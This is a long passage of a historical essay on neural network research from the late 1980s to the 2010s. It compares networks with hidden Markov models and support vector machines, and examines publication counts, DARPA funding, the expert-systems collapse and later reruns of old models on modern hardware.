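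Other games proved harder. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, which used a related method, lost most of its games to an ordinary chess program in 1995. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair argued that backgammon is unusually suited to self-play because the dice force players into a wide variety of positions and small errors in an estimate seldom ruin a game. They trained a fairly good backgammon player by making random changes to a network's weights and favouring the versions that won. TD-Gammon's success was therefore partly due to the game itself. It also had an advantage over NETtalk and the digit readers because it could generate as many training examples as computing time allowed.

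### Speech

Speech recognition was the largest field in which networks failed to displace an established rival. Most systems used hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each part of each sound. At every step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next. Each state has its own probabilities of producing various sounds. The probability of a sequence of states *s* and sounds *x* is the product of *P*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁) × *P*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) over all steps.

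A hidden Markov model represents slow speech by staying longer in a state, so it handles differences in timing without extra work. An efficient algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states for a recording, and another estimates the model's probabilities from recordings and their written transcripts, without anyone marking where each sound begins. To recognise sentences, engineers joined the word models together and included the probabilities of one word following another.

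Networks could beat hidden Markov models on small parts of speech recognition. In 1989 Alex Waibel and his colleagues used a network that shared weights across time, much as LeCun's shared them across an image, to distinguish *b*, *d* and *g* in the speech of three Japanese speakers. It got 98.5 per cent right, against 93.7 per cent for their best hidden Markov model. But they had isolated the sounds beforehand, and there were only three to choose from. Training was also slow. LeCun and colleagues mention a network of Waibel's with about 18,000 connections that took 18 days to train on a small supercomputer.

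Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan proposed a compromise in which a neural network estimated the state probabilities and a hidden Markov model handled the sequence of states. In the 1990s, systems like this came close to the best conventional ones, but they usually needed special hardware for training, and each improvement to the conventional systems raised the standard they had to match. A team with a good speech recogniser had little reason to replace its central part for a similar error rate. Conventional hidden Markov model systems kept the lead until about 2010.

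### How a support vector machine works

The support vector machine, or SVM, did more than any other rival to draw machine-learning specialists away from networks. It came from the same laboratory as the digit reader. Bernhard Boser, one of LeCun's co-authors in 1989, published its main idea with Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik in 1992. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended the method in 1995 to data that no boundary separates perfectly.

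Suppose the examples are numbers on a line, with 1 and 2 in one class and 4 and 6 in the other. A perceptron may stop at any boundary between 2 and 4. An SVM puts it at 3, as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Only 2 and 4, the support vectors, determine this boundary, so moving the 6 to 10 would not change it. A wide margin is useful because new examples that differ slightly from the old ones still fall on the correct side.

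With many inputs the boundary is *w*·*x* + *b* = 0, where *w* is a list of weights and *w*·*x* is the weighted sum of the inputs. Each training example *xᵢ* has a label *yᵢ* of +1 or −1. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that

minimise ½‖*w*‖² subject to *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example

The nearest examples lie at a distance of 1/‖*w*‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. Cortes and Vapnik allowed some examples to fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty that the user sets.

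This still gives a flat boundary, with the same limits as a perceptron. Adding products of the inputs would remove the limits, as it does for exclusive-or, but this is impractical for images, because a 256-pixel image has over 180 million products of up to four pixel values. The SVM avoids calculating them because both training and classification need only a measure of similarity between pairs of examples, called a kernel. For products of up to two inputs, the kernel can be *K*(*x*, *z*) = (1 + *x*·*z*)².

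Exclusive-or shows how this works without any hidden units to train. Here −1 stands for off and +1 for on. The similarity of a pattern to itself is (1 + 2)² = 9, and its similarity to each of the other three is 1. In the solution, each of the four patterns has a weight of ⅛, positive if its correct answer is on and negative if it is off. For the pattern (+1, −1), the weighted similarities add up to (9 + 1 − 1 − 1)/8 = 1, so the answer is on. For (+1, +1), they add up to (1 + 1 − 9 − 1)/8 = −1, so the answer is off.

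Training an SVM is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Two laboratories with the same data and settings will get the same classifier. Training a neural network involved random starting weights, a learning rate, a choice of layers and a decision about when to stop, and any of these could cause a bad result. People who had watched a network get stuck had good reason to like SVMs. Vapnik's theory also related the margin to the expected error on new cases.

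Some of this appeal was misleading. The single optimum is the best solution only for a particular kernel and penalty, which the user still has to choose. It may also classify new cases less accurately than a network whose training stopped at an imperfect solution.

### Handwritten digits in the 1990s

Cortes and Vapnik tested the SVM on the zip-code digits. Using products of two to seven pixels as features, it misclassified 4.2 to 4.7 per cent of the test set, compared with 5.1 per cent for the convolutional network, 16 or 17 per cent for standard decision trees, and about 2.5 per cent for people. The test set had about 2,000 images, so the SVM made at most about 18 fewer errors than the network, a difference that could be due to chance. But the SVM matched a carefully designed network without any built-in knowledge of images.

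A larger collection, later known as MNIST, had 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* gives the best comparison of methods, covering training time, recognition time and memory as well as accuracy. LeCun, Jackel, Cortes, Vapnik and their co-authors included experts with a stake in different methods, so neither the SVM nor the convolutional network is likely to have been carelessly tuned. The 1998 paper on cheque reading updated the results.

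| Method | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer of weights | Straightened | 8.4% |
| Nearest stored examples | Straightened | 2.4% |
| Network with 300 ordinary hidden units | Straightened | 1.6% |
| SVM | Straightened | 1.1% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | Original | 0.95% |
| SVM | Original plus shifted copies | 0.8% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | Original plus distorted copies | 0.8% |
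| Three convolutional networks combined | Original plus distorted copies | 0.7% |

In a lecture eight years after the 1998 paper, LeCun (2006) still gave 0.8 per cent as his network's result. The difference between 1.1 and 0.95 per cent is 15 digits out of 10,000, which could easily be due to chance, so accuracy gave no strong reason to prefer either method. The 1998 paper called the SVM's performance remarkable because it would do just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. Scrambling would remove the convolutional network's main advantage. But the network was much faster once trained. LeNet-5 needed about 400,000 multiplications to read a digit, compared with about 14 million for a full SVM, though a compressed version of the SVM needed only slightly more than the network.

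### Structure, data and the limits of benchmarks

Networks did best on these tasks when their designers built in knowledge of the problem and had plenty of examples. The zip-code and cheque readers had shared weights and thousands of digits, and TD-Gammon had expert features and unlimited games. On NETtalk's task, with 1,000 words and an unstructured network, decision trees caught up once they had the right statistics. For Dutch, a compressed table of letter patterns with default pronunciations outperformed a backpropagation network. Many researchers in the 1990s had only a few hundred or a few thousand examples and no obvious structure to build in, so switching to an SVM was a sensible choice that fashion isn't needed to explain.

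The evidence is much weaker on whether networks had reached their limit. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) recommends digits as a benchmark for comparing methods, but notes that reading single digits is only one part of a practical reading system. A benchmark ranks methods on one task, with the data and computers of its day. Suppose one method has an error of 10 per cent with 1,000 examples, and its error falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in data. Another starts at 15 per cent, but its error halves with each increase. The two are nearly equal at 10,000 examples, and at 100,000 the second has an error of 3.75 per cent against 6.4 for the first. A test at 1,000 examples would correctly favour the first method for anyone with that much data, but would mislead anyone planning for the next decade.

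Researchers only occasionally measured how accuracy changed with the amount of training data. Dietterich and colleagues compared ID3 and backpropagation on training sets of 50 to 1,000 words and found that the network got more whole words right at every size. That range was too narrow to show what would happen with 20,000 words, and the larger experiment required too much computation. The computation for SVMs grew faster than the number of examples, because a kernel compares examples in pairs. A training set of 60,000 digits makes about 1.8 billion pairs, and the 1.2 million photographs used in the 2012 ImageNet contest would make about 720 billion. By contrast, one pass of backpropagation over the training set takes time proportional to the number of examples if the network's size is fixed.

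Convolutional networks had already outperformed support vector machines (SVMs) on harder images. LeCun (2004) photographed 50 toys, such as animals, cars and aeroplanes, from many angles and in different light, then tested the classifiers on toys they had not trained on. SVMs misclassified about 13 per cent and convolutional networks about 7 per cent. The SVM proved impractical on images with cluttered backgrounds. LeCun had designed both the test and the winning method, and toys seen from every side suit a network built to ignore small changes in position. Still, the gap of about six percentage points was far larger than any in the digit tests.

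## Publication counts, funding records and recollections

Few machine-learning specialists still worked on neural networks by 2004, when convolutional networks beat SVMs on LeCun's photographs of toys. The researchers who continued remember the years from about 1995 to 2007 as a winter. Yet networks had overtaken symbolic AI by the mid-1990s in one large count of the scientific literature, and DARPA funded a neural network programme until about 1996.

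### Two ways of counting

McCain's 2005 poster, *Explorations in Bibliometric Historiography*, counted clusters of research rather than papers. Her data came from the 1984 to 1991 annual files of ISI, the company that then ran the main citation index. Two older papers are linked when a new paper cites both, and the link is strong if many new papers do so. A group of strongly linked papers forms a cluster, which usually corresponds to a line of research. McCain traced the clusters from year to year through the few papers that kept appearing in them. In the early years she found two parallel lines, one on neural networks and one on simulated annealing, the slow-cooling procedure that Boltzmann machines use. From 1989 to 1990, the number of clusters on neural networks rose eightfold.

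This does not mean that the number of papers rose eightfold. Links count only above a certain strength, so a small increase in citations can create many clusters at once. If a link needs ten shared citations and eight topics have nine each, none appears as a cluster, but two more citations for each topic would make all eight appear. The cluster that McCain mapped for 1989 already held seven groups of documents, on subjects ranging from backpropagation to spin glasses and optical hardware for Hopfield's network, so it may well have been close to splitting. New journals may also have contributed, since their papers could create links only once ISI indexed them. The rise in clusters is still good evidence that the subject was dividing into specialities, and it puts this stage of the boom about four years after the backpropagation papers.

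McCain also mapped the works that had at least 100 citations in the literature of 1980 to 1991. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* qualified, but on her map none of the other works cites it, although Rumelhart and his colleagues discussed the book at length in the PDP volumes. Those citations are probably missing because the index did not cover references in book chapters, one of the main ways the PDP group published.

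Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, compared networks with symbolic AI over a much longer period. In February 2018 they ran two searches of the Web of Science, a database that grew out of ISI's index. The search for connectionist work used terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "backprop", "Hopfield network" and "deep learning", and returned 106,278 publications. The search for symbolic work used terms such as "expert system", "knowledge representation", "theorem prover" and the names of the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, and returned 65,522. They counted the works cited by each group, adjusted for the size of the database, and plotted the ratio from 1935 to 2005. Symbolic AI was ahead from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionism was clearly ahead by the mid-1990s.

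The ratio of network to symbolic works can rise when symbolic AI shrinks, even if network research does not grow. The search also leaves out the plain phrase "neural network", so it misses papers that use no more specific term. The chart begins in 1935, before any of the main search terms existed, so its early part must consist of old works that later papers cite. A work from the 1990s that hardly anyone noticed until the 2010s can likewise add to the total for the 1990s, so the chart partly shows that decade as researchers saw it in 2018.

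### "Neural networks" in the title

In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, three researchers at Microsoft, wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour in research over the previous five years. They cited the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the leading conference on neural computation, who had remarked that papers submitted in 2000 were less likely to be accepted if their titles included "neural networks". The organisers said that papers did better if their titles mentioned SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods, a way of approximating difficult probabilities.

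Simard and colleagues report this second-hand and do not give the size of the effect. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2000 Venue Overview* lists 152 accepted papers, and the Menrva Books website's description of the proceedings gives an acceptance rate of about 30 per cent, which implies roughly 500 submissions. If 60 of these had the phrase in their titles and only 12 were accepted, their acceptance rate would be 20 per cent, but chance alone would produce a rate at least that low about one time in twenty. Even a larger gap would not prove prejudice, because specialists may have preferred to name a particular model or problem, leaving the general phrase to newcomers whose papers had other weaknesses. The report is better evidence of what the organisers and their audience believed about networks than of how reviewers behaved.

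Simard and colleagues thought research had slowed because people believed that training a network required "arcane black magic". Fifteen years later, a French computer vision researcher gave Cardon and colleagues a similar account, recalling that five laboratories in the world knew how to make networks work and that other groups could not train them. Because the two accounts come from such different times and places, the poor reputation of networks probably had a practical basis, and reviewers had some reason to doubt a method that few people could reproduce.

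The three Microsoft researchers tried to remove that reason. They left out momentum and several other refinements, and trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits. With shifted, rotated and skewed copies of the digits, the network misread 0.6 per cent of the test set, the same as the best SVM trained on copies of this kind. With randomly warped copies, which imitate an unsteady hand, it misread 0.4 per cent, the best result they knew of. Neural networks were therefore at least as accurate on this benchmark as the more fashionable SVMs, and their performance was still improving after their reputation had fallen.

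### Reconciling the counts with the winter

Much of the disagreement comes from what networks are compared with. Cardon and colleagues compared them with symbolic AI, while the people who remember a winter had lost ground to SVMs and Bayesian methods, which the ratio excludes. Symbolic AI was also losing support, so networks could gain on it while losing to newer methods. *Between the Booms*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999.

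Many of the papers may also have come from people who used networks but did not study them. An engineer could use a standard backpropagation program to predict river levels or the strength of steel, and publish the result in a hydrology or metallurgy journal. That paper would count as much in a database as one at NIPS. The search terms probably favour such work, because applied papers often use the phrase "artificial neural network", while specialists tend to drop "artificial".

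If this explanation is right, teachers and companies should have stayed interested in neural networks while the research elite lost interest, and there is some evidence that they did. The Communications of the ACM column includes a recollection from Manchester University, where the columnist, then a student, helped to write a profile of the AI group in 1994. The head of the group described most of AI as thrashing around, but named neural networks as the newest of perhaps three successes. Students who started the course a year later learned about them in their second year. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which became the standard one, had a chapter on neural networks among its 27. NCR began selling its cheque reader in 1996, and HNC, a San Diego company, had a profitable business in networks that detected card fraud. Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company, bought HNC in 2002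 for about 800 million dollars.

A proper test of the explanation would need the count broken down by field and by the standing of the journal, and the published ratio has no such breakdown. The importance of applied papers therefore remains a plausible guess. The point about rivals is firmer because it follows directly from the search terms.

### Who paid for the revival

The acknowledgements in the main papers show who funded the early work. The National Science Foundation paid for part of Hopfield's work at the California Institute of Technology, and he also had a post at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private Californian funder that also supported work on the Boltzmann machine. DARPA is not among these sponsors. The main ideas of the revival came before the large government programmes,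 so those programmes cannot have caused the ideas, though they may have helped to spread them.

DARPA became seriously interested in neural networks in the summer of 1987. That year a conference on the subject in San Diego drew about 2,000 people, and when the agency asked for position papers it received almost 300. Jasper Lupo, who commissioned the inquiry, gave the reasons in his foreword to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989): symbolic AI was being seriously re-examined, Europe and Japan were promoting their own programmes, and experts disagreed about whether networks were a new era in computing or old promises repackaged. The study's panels heard about 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988.

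Bernard Widrow, who had left network research for signal processing in the 1960s, directed the study. He wrote that several government agencies, including DARPA, were funding the field "at low levels", and that employees of many companies met at lunchtime to work on networks unofficially. He also worried about hype, which he thought the field attracted because its researchers talked about modelling the brain. The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to the panels shortly before his death, asked what networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques could do the same tasks.

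The panels included many people who stood to gain from a large programme. Robert Hecht-Nielsen of HNC sat on one. Leon Cooper, who helped plan the programme, was a founder of Nestor, which sold network software. Others came from defence contractors such as Hughes Aircraft and TRW. Their proposal is therefore weak evidence of what the field needed. *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, an article by Pennisi from late 1988, put the suggested sum at more than 400 million dollars over eight years. *Military Funding*, a student web page that draws on an essay by Tyler Folsom, gives 390 million.

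On 8 November 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that DARPA would spend 33 million dollars over the next 17 months and then review the results before deciding whether to spend more. The proposal had been for 400 million dollars over eight years, or about 50 million a year. DARPA refused to commit to eight years, but the programme it approved came to about 23 million a year, nearly half the proposed rate.

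The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described the programme in advance as a two-year "seed grant" that would focus first on sonar signals, continuous speech and automatic target recognition. Much of the money was for answering a question close to Feynman's last one: how networks compared with Bayesian classifiers, which assign an input to the most probable class, on speed, accuracy and cost.

### What DARPA's money bought

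Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA’s Role in Machine Learning*, report that the exploratory phase went well enough for DARPA to start a full programme, and that the two phases together lasted eight years. The agency thus supported networks for about as long as Widrow's study had proposed, though the article does not give the total cost. Alspector and Dietterich write that networks showed "clear superiority" in tests on speech, sonar and target recognition. This is hard to reconcile with the record in continuous speech, where hidden Markov models kept the lead until about 2010. Alspector had served on one of the panels in 1987 and later designed neural network chips, and DARPA supported the article, so its assessment of the programme is not independent.

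Some of the money went into special chips. Network training consists mostly of multiplications and additions that a machine can do in parallel, so a chip built for these operations could be much faster than an ordinary processor. Intel built two such chips, and Adaptive Solutions sold another. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that the special designs soon lost their advantage. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, a special chip that starts ten times faster loses its lead after five years, and part of that time goes into writing software for it. Dan Hammerstrom, who founded Adaptive Solutions, later asked why anyone would design a new architecture when the next generation of ordinary chips would double performance for the same price. Researchers therefore had to wait for general improvements in computing, which they could do little to speed up.

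Even during the boom, neural networks were a small part of DARPA's spending on machine intelligence. Its Strategic Computing programme, which concentrated on expert systems, computer vision, speech and parallel computers, cost about a billion dollars between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman's detailed history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), has no index entry for "neural networks". The National Science Foundation spent even less on networks. Paul Werbos, an early discoverer of backpropagation, called its efforts "small-scale" but efficient in *Neural Networks for Flight Control*. He was arguing for a programme at NASA, so he had reason to make existing support look thin.

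### The collapse of expert systems

Symbolic AI had its own boom and bust in these years. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, for example, used about 600 rules to diagnose blood infections, and XCON helped the computer maker DEC configure its machines. In the mid-1980s, companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp grew rapidly by selling software and advice for building such systems.

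The market collapsed a few years later. Cardon and colleagues report that the systems were complicated and of limited use, and that many required an expensive workstation designed for the Lisp language while ordinary personal computers were becoming cheap and powerful. Start-ups failed, and companies stopped funding projects because they had "AI" in the name. Rule-based programs survived, often as "business logic", according to the Communications of the ACM column. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes how Strategic Computing disappeared after about 1990 into a government initiative on supercomputers and computer networks.

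People often call the collapse of the expert-systems market the AI winter, which makes it easy to confuse with the later winter in network research. The collapse is a poor explanation of why network research flattened, because the number of network clusters rose eightfold just after the market had begun to fall. It probably helped to start the boom, since Lupo's foreword suggests that doubts about AI encouraged DARPA to look at networks. It may have done harm later by making investors wary of any new claim about intelligent machines, but the sale of HNC shows that they would still pay for a network that made money.

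Falling computer prices also allowed more researchers to take part. From 1964 to 1974, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received three-quarters of the money that ARPA and the US Air Force spent on AI, according to figures by the sociologist James Fleck that Cardon and colleagues cite. Those universities also had the large machines. In the 1980s a psychology or physics department could afford its own computer, so researchers outside the favoured groups no longer needed the approval of symbolic AI's leaders to try their ideas. This is one reason the social and technical explanations of the revival are hard to separate.

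### The later lean years

DARPA's eight years of support ended in about 1996, and its next programme on neural networks, called Deep Learning, began in 2009. Alspector and Dietterich describe the interval as "a bit of a downturn", while a French vision researcher called it "a colossal winter". Both descriptions may be fair, since the end of one programme has little effect on an agency that runs many, but the end of a grant can close a laboratory.

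Cardon and colleagues write that from 1995 to 2007 the groups around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio depended exclusively on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 2004 CIFAR started a neural computation programme under his direction and brought the scattered groups together at regular meetings, much as the PDP researchers had met in the early 1980s.

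"Exclusively" is too strong, because LeCun worked at AT&T's research laboratories until 2002 and Microsoft paid for the work of Simard and colleagues. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, also continued to develop LSTM throughout the period. The Canadian programme began nine years after the supposed start of the winter, so it cannot have sustained the field during those years. It probably mattered because it gave a few experts in a difficult craft a reason to keep practising it and to compare notes.

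By 2007 these groups were campaigning openly. When that year's NIPS conference rejected their proposals, they held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and took participants there by road. In a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun told his colleagues that they had caught "convexitis", an excessive attachment to problems with a single best solution. He argued that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory needs to change. Another French interviewee, a pioneer of deep learning, remembered reviewers who objected to every network paper for lacking such a guarantee.

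### How the old verdict came undone

Olazaran's history of the perceptron dispute also covers the revival. He argues that the mathematics was the same as in 1969, but researchers now interpreted it differently. Symbolic AI's supporters had treated Minsky and Papert's theorems as the end of the subject, while the PDP group treated them as a statement of the problem that backpropagation solved. Network researchers then rewrote the history of the dispute, claiming that Minsky and Papert's book, once credited with exposing a mistake, had unfairly stopped a promising field.

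This explains why the revival needed allies as well as results. In 1982 a physicist of Hopfield's standing could ignore computer scientists' opinions because his career did not depend on them. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote for psychologists, who had their own reasons to want a learning model. The revived field grew up mainly outside the three leading centres of AI, so its critics did not control its journals or most of its jobs.

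Olazaran's emphasis on interpretation is less convincing when he discusses the new algorithms. The dispute reopened just after researchers found a way to train hidden units, so its reopening does not need a purely social explanation.

### The participants' explanations

In talks after deep learning had succeeded, Hinton listed four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed in the 1980s and 1990s. He said that the labelled training sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers chose the starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of unit, with an S-shaped curve instead of a rectified one. The list is useful because later experiments can test each reason. Researchers later fixed all four problems, and none of them concerns rival methods, money or reputation.

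McClelland gave a more mixed account in the slides for a 2017 talk, *Neural Networks for Cognition and Cognitive Neuroscience*. Under the heading "A second neural network winter?", he wrote that the early promise did not seem to be paying off by the late 1990s, that people thought extra layers did more harm than good because of vanishing gradients, and that Bayesian methods had become popular. He added that Stanford's computer science department stopped teaching backpropagation. McClelland was a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s and did not move to Stanford until 2006, so if the department stopped before then, he knew of it only from others.

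He attributed the recovery to a thousandfold increase in computing, huge data sets, neglected inventions such as LSTM, and a new generation of researchers. On another slide, he said that computers become a thousand times faster every twenty years. But in the review he wrote with Thomas, he put the increase between the early 1990s and the deep-learning era at perhaps a millionfold. Part of this thousandfold difference may depend on whether one counts the speed of a typical computer or all the processors that a laboratory can use at once.

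The witnesses also disagree about dates.

| Source | What they describe | When networks were out of favour |
|---|---|---|
| Simard and colleagues | Research, as they saw it in 2003 | From about 1998 |
| McClelland | AI | By the late 1990s |
| Cardon and colleagues | Institutional support and acceptance of papers | 1995 to 2007 |
| Communications of the ACM | The standing of networks in computer science | Until the 2010s, despite a flurry in the mid-1990s |
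| Alspector and Dietterich | DARPA funding | Between about 1996 and 2009 |

Simard and colleagues are probably the best source on the start of the decline, because they wrote while it was happening and could not have known that neural networks would return.

### Hindsight and missing witnesses

Explanations of a setback tend to change once people know how it ended. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues thought progress had stalled for lack of a way to train each layer in advance without labels, and for several years many researchers agreed. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 did not use this method, and Hinton did not include its absence among his four reasons. He may well have been right to change his mind, but if he had listed his reasons in 2007, he would have given a different cause for the same events.

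Roland and Shiman had similar problems when they wrote their history for DARPA. The official in charge wanted them to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues, but they insisted on using documents as well. The veterans disagreed about the programme's aims and achievements but were reluctant to criticise one another on the record. As far as the historians could tell, everyone they interviewed left something out, though nobody lied. Many of the most useful papers came from the attics and garages of former employees.

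Recollections can still be accurate about the main point. One of Cardon's interviewees recalled error rates of 17 per cent for Hinton's team at the 2012 contest and just over 27 per cent for its best rival. The official figures were 15.3 and 26.2, so the remembered gap was within a point of the true one. The same person joked that Alex Krizhevsky, who presented the result, was about seventeen and knew nothing about the field. Krizhevsky was a doctoral student who had worked on image recognition for several years, so the joke is better evidence of the audience's surprise than of his background.

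A more serious problem is that all three researchers Cardon and colleagues interviewed had taken part in the revival of networks. *Talking Nets*, a 1998 book of interviews by James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld, has the advantage that its subjects spoke before deep learning, so they could not adjust their stories to fit its success. But they had also helped to build the field. They included Widrow, Grossberg, Rumelhart, Hinton and Werbos, and Anderson himself had organised the La Jolla meeting with Hinton.

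Supporters of other neglected ideas were just as persistent. In the mid-1990s some people considered artificial life, the study of programs that reproduce and evolve, one of the three main approaches to intelligence, along with symbolic AI and connectionism. It faded as a separate discipline and did not return the way connectionism did. Its supporters could also describe rejected papers and lost grants, but few historians ask them because there is no later success to explain. If we look only at neural networks, persistence seems to lead to success, and every rejection looks like a reviewer's mistake.

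The most useful witnesses would be people who left neural network research in the 1990s, such as a student who switched to support vector machines in 1998 or an engineer who gave up on a network that would not train. They could say whether they left because of weak results, lack of money or fear of rejection, but histories and interviews rarely include them.

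## Old models rerun with later computers and data

A student who gave up on a neural network in 1995 could not tell whether it needed a better training method, more examples or just a faster computer. Anyone can now rebuild an old network, change one of these and see whether it improves. Most reruns change several at once, but they are still the closest thing to an experiment on why progress slowed.

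### The zip-code network on a laptop

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt the Bell Laboratories network that read handwritten zip codes in 1989. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and randomly selected as many training and test images as the original work used. He had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out, such as the exact connections between the first two hidden layers, and he used plain gradient descent instead of the more elaborate version used in 1989.

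The 1989 training run took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. His copy misclassified 4.1 per cent of the test digits, against 5.0 per cent for the original, a difference that could easily come from chance or from the substitute digits. The faster computer therefore did little or nothing for accuracy by itself. It could improve accuracy only if someone used it to train a larger network, train on more examples or try more ideas.

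Karpathy then kept the number of training digits and the general design the same, and brought in later training methods one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 4.1% |
| A measure of error designed for choosing between classes | 23 | 4.4% |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight | 23 | 3.6% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.2% |
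| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.6% |

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. All the changes together removed about 60 per cent of the errors. The largest single improvement came with the shifted images, which need no new mathematics. Rectified units made no substantial difference on their own, although Hinton lists the wrong kind of unit among his four reasons. This is not surprising in a network with only four layers of weights, because the error signal has few layers in which to vanish.

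The improved training would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation, a feasible run for a laboratory. This is good evidence that a lack of know-how caused some of the original network's errors. The exact figures are less certain. Karpathy judged his changes by their results on the test digits, so the final version's measured accuracy is probably slightly too high, and half a percentage point is only ten test digits.

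He also trained on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many as the original. With the old methods, the error fell by a third, from 4.1 to 2.7 per cent, and adding the later methods brought it down to about 1.25 per cent. But this run made 100 passes through the larger set, or five million presentations of a digit, about 30 times as many as the original. It would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation. Bell Laboratories could have paid people to label more digits, but would then have needed a faster computer to make full use of them.

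Newer designs did not help Karpathy much. His miniature transformer of about the same size could not match the convolutional network. He thought further improvement would need a larger network, and concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

By 2010 many specialists believed that deep networks needed special methods, such as Hinton's layer-by-layer training of 2006. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, working with Schmidhuber in Lugano, asked whether ordinary deep networks failed or just needed more training. In their networks, every unit connected to all the units in the next layer. They trained these networks on MNIST with backpropagation, without momentum, shared weights or layer-by-layer training.

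Cireşan and his co-authors trained their networks on a graphics card, a device built to draw the images in video games, which does many simple calculations at the same time. It ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It took 114.5 hours to train and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 per cent. Without the card, training would have taken about 190 days. On a processor of the late 1990s, which they thought was at least 20 times slower again, it would have taken more than ten years.

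The best published results until then were 0.39 and 0.40 per cent, both from more complicated methods. Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better, but a difference of four or five digits in 10,000 could be chance. A more informative comparison is with the plain network of Simard and his colleagues, which reached 0.70 per cent in 2003 with one hidden layer of 800 units. They too had trained on randomly warped copies of the digits, so most of the improvement since then probably came from larger networks and longer training. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 0.31 per cent for several such networks combined.

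The training data changed as well as the graphics card. Before every pass, the program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 digits again, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The number of weight updates suggests that it trained on roughly 80 million images. The researchers thought this variety explained how a network with millions of weights could generalise so well. They did not report results for their largest networks trained on the unaltered digits, so it is unknown how much the extra computing would have helped without the extra images.

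Their training method was old, but their settings were better than those of many early networks. Each unit used an S-shaped curve with a slope of up to 1.14, against 0.25 for the logistic function. They drew the starting weights evenly from between −0.05 and 0.05, a variance of about 0.0008. A layer with 1,000 inputs per unit therefore multiplies the signal's variance by up to about 1,000 × 0.0008 × 1.14², or roughly 1. Signals thus stayed usable at the start of training, and a network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units reached an error rate of 0.44 per cent. The experiment shows that backpropagation could train deep networks without a new algorithm, but badly chosen starting weights and logistic units may still have held back many earlier networks.

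This result is strong evidence against the explanation Hinton's group favoured in 2006, at least for tasks with many labelled examples. Cireşan and his colleagues accepted that training each layer in advance seemed promising for small training sets.

### The past tense again

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, also revisited Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense task, but replaced the original network with a pair of LSTM networks of a kind used in machine translation. The first reads the sounds of a verb in order. The second produces the past tense one sound at a time and can look back at what the first recorded about each sound. This design does not need to code words as triples, so it can represent *slit* and *silt* as the same sounds in a different order. Rumelhart and McClelland needed their code to keep the network small enough for their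 computers, so some of the faults that Pinker and Prince found in the code came from limited computing power.

They took 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and trained on 80 per cent of the full set. They compared the results with those of a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns many weighted rules, an approach much like the one Pinker and Prince had sketched.

| Verbs | Network correct | Rule program correct |
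|---|---|---|
| Regular, in training | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Irregular, in training | 97.6% | 0% |
| Regular, new | 98.9% | 100% |
| Irregular, new | 28.6% | 0% |
| All new verbs | 95.1% | 94.5% |

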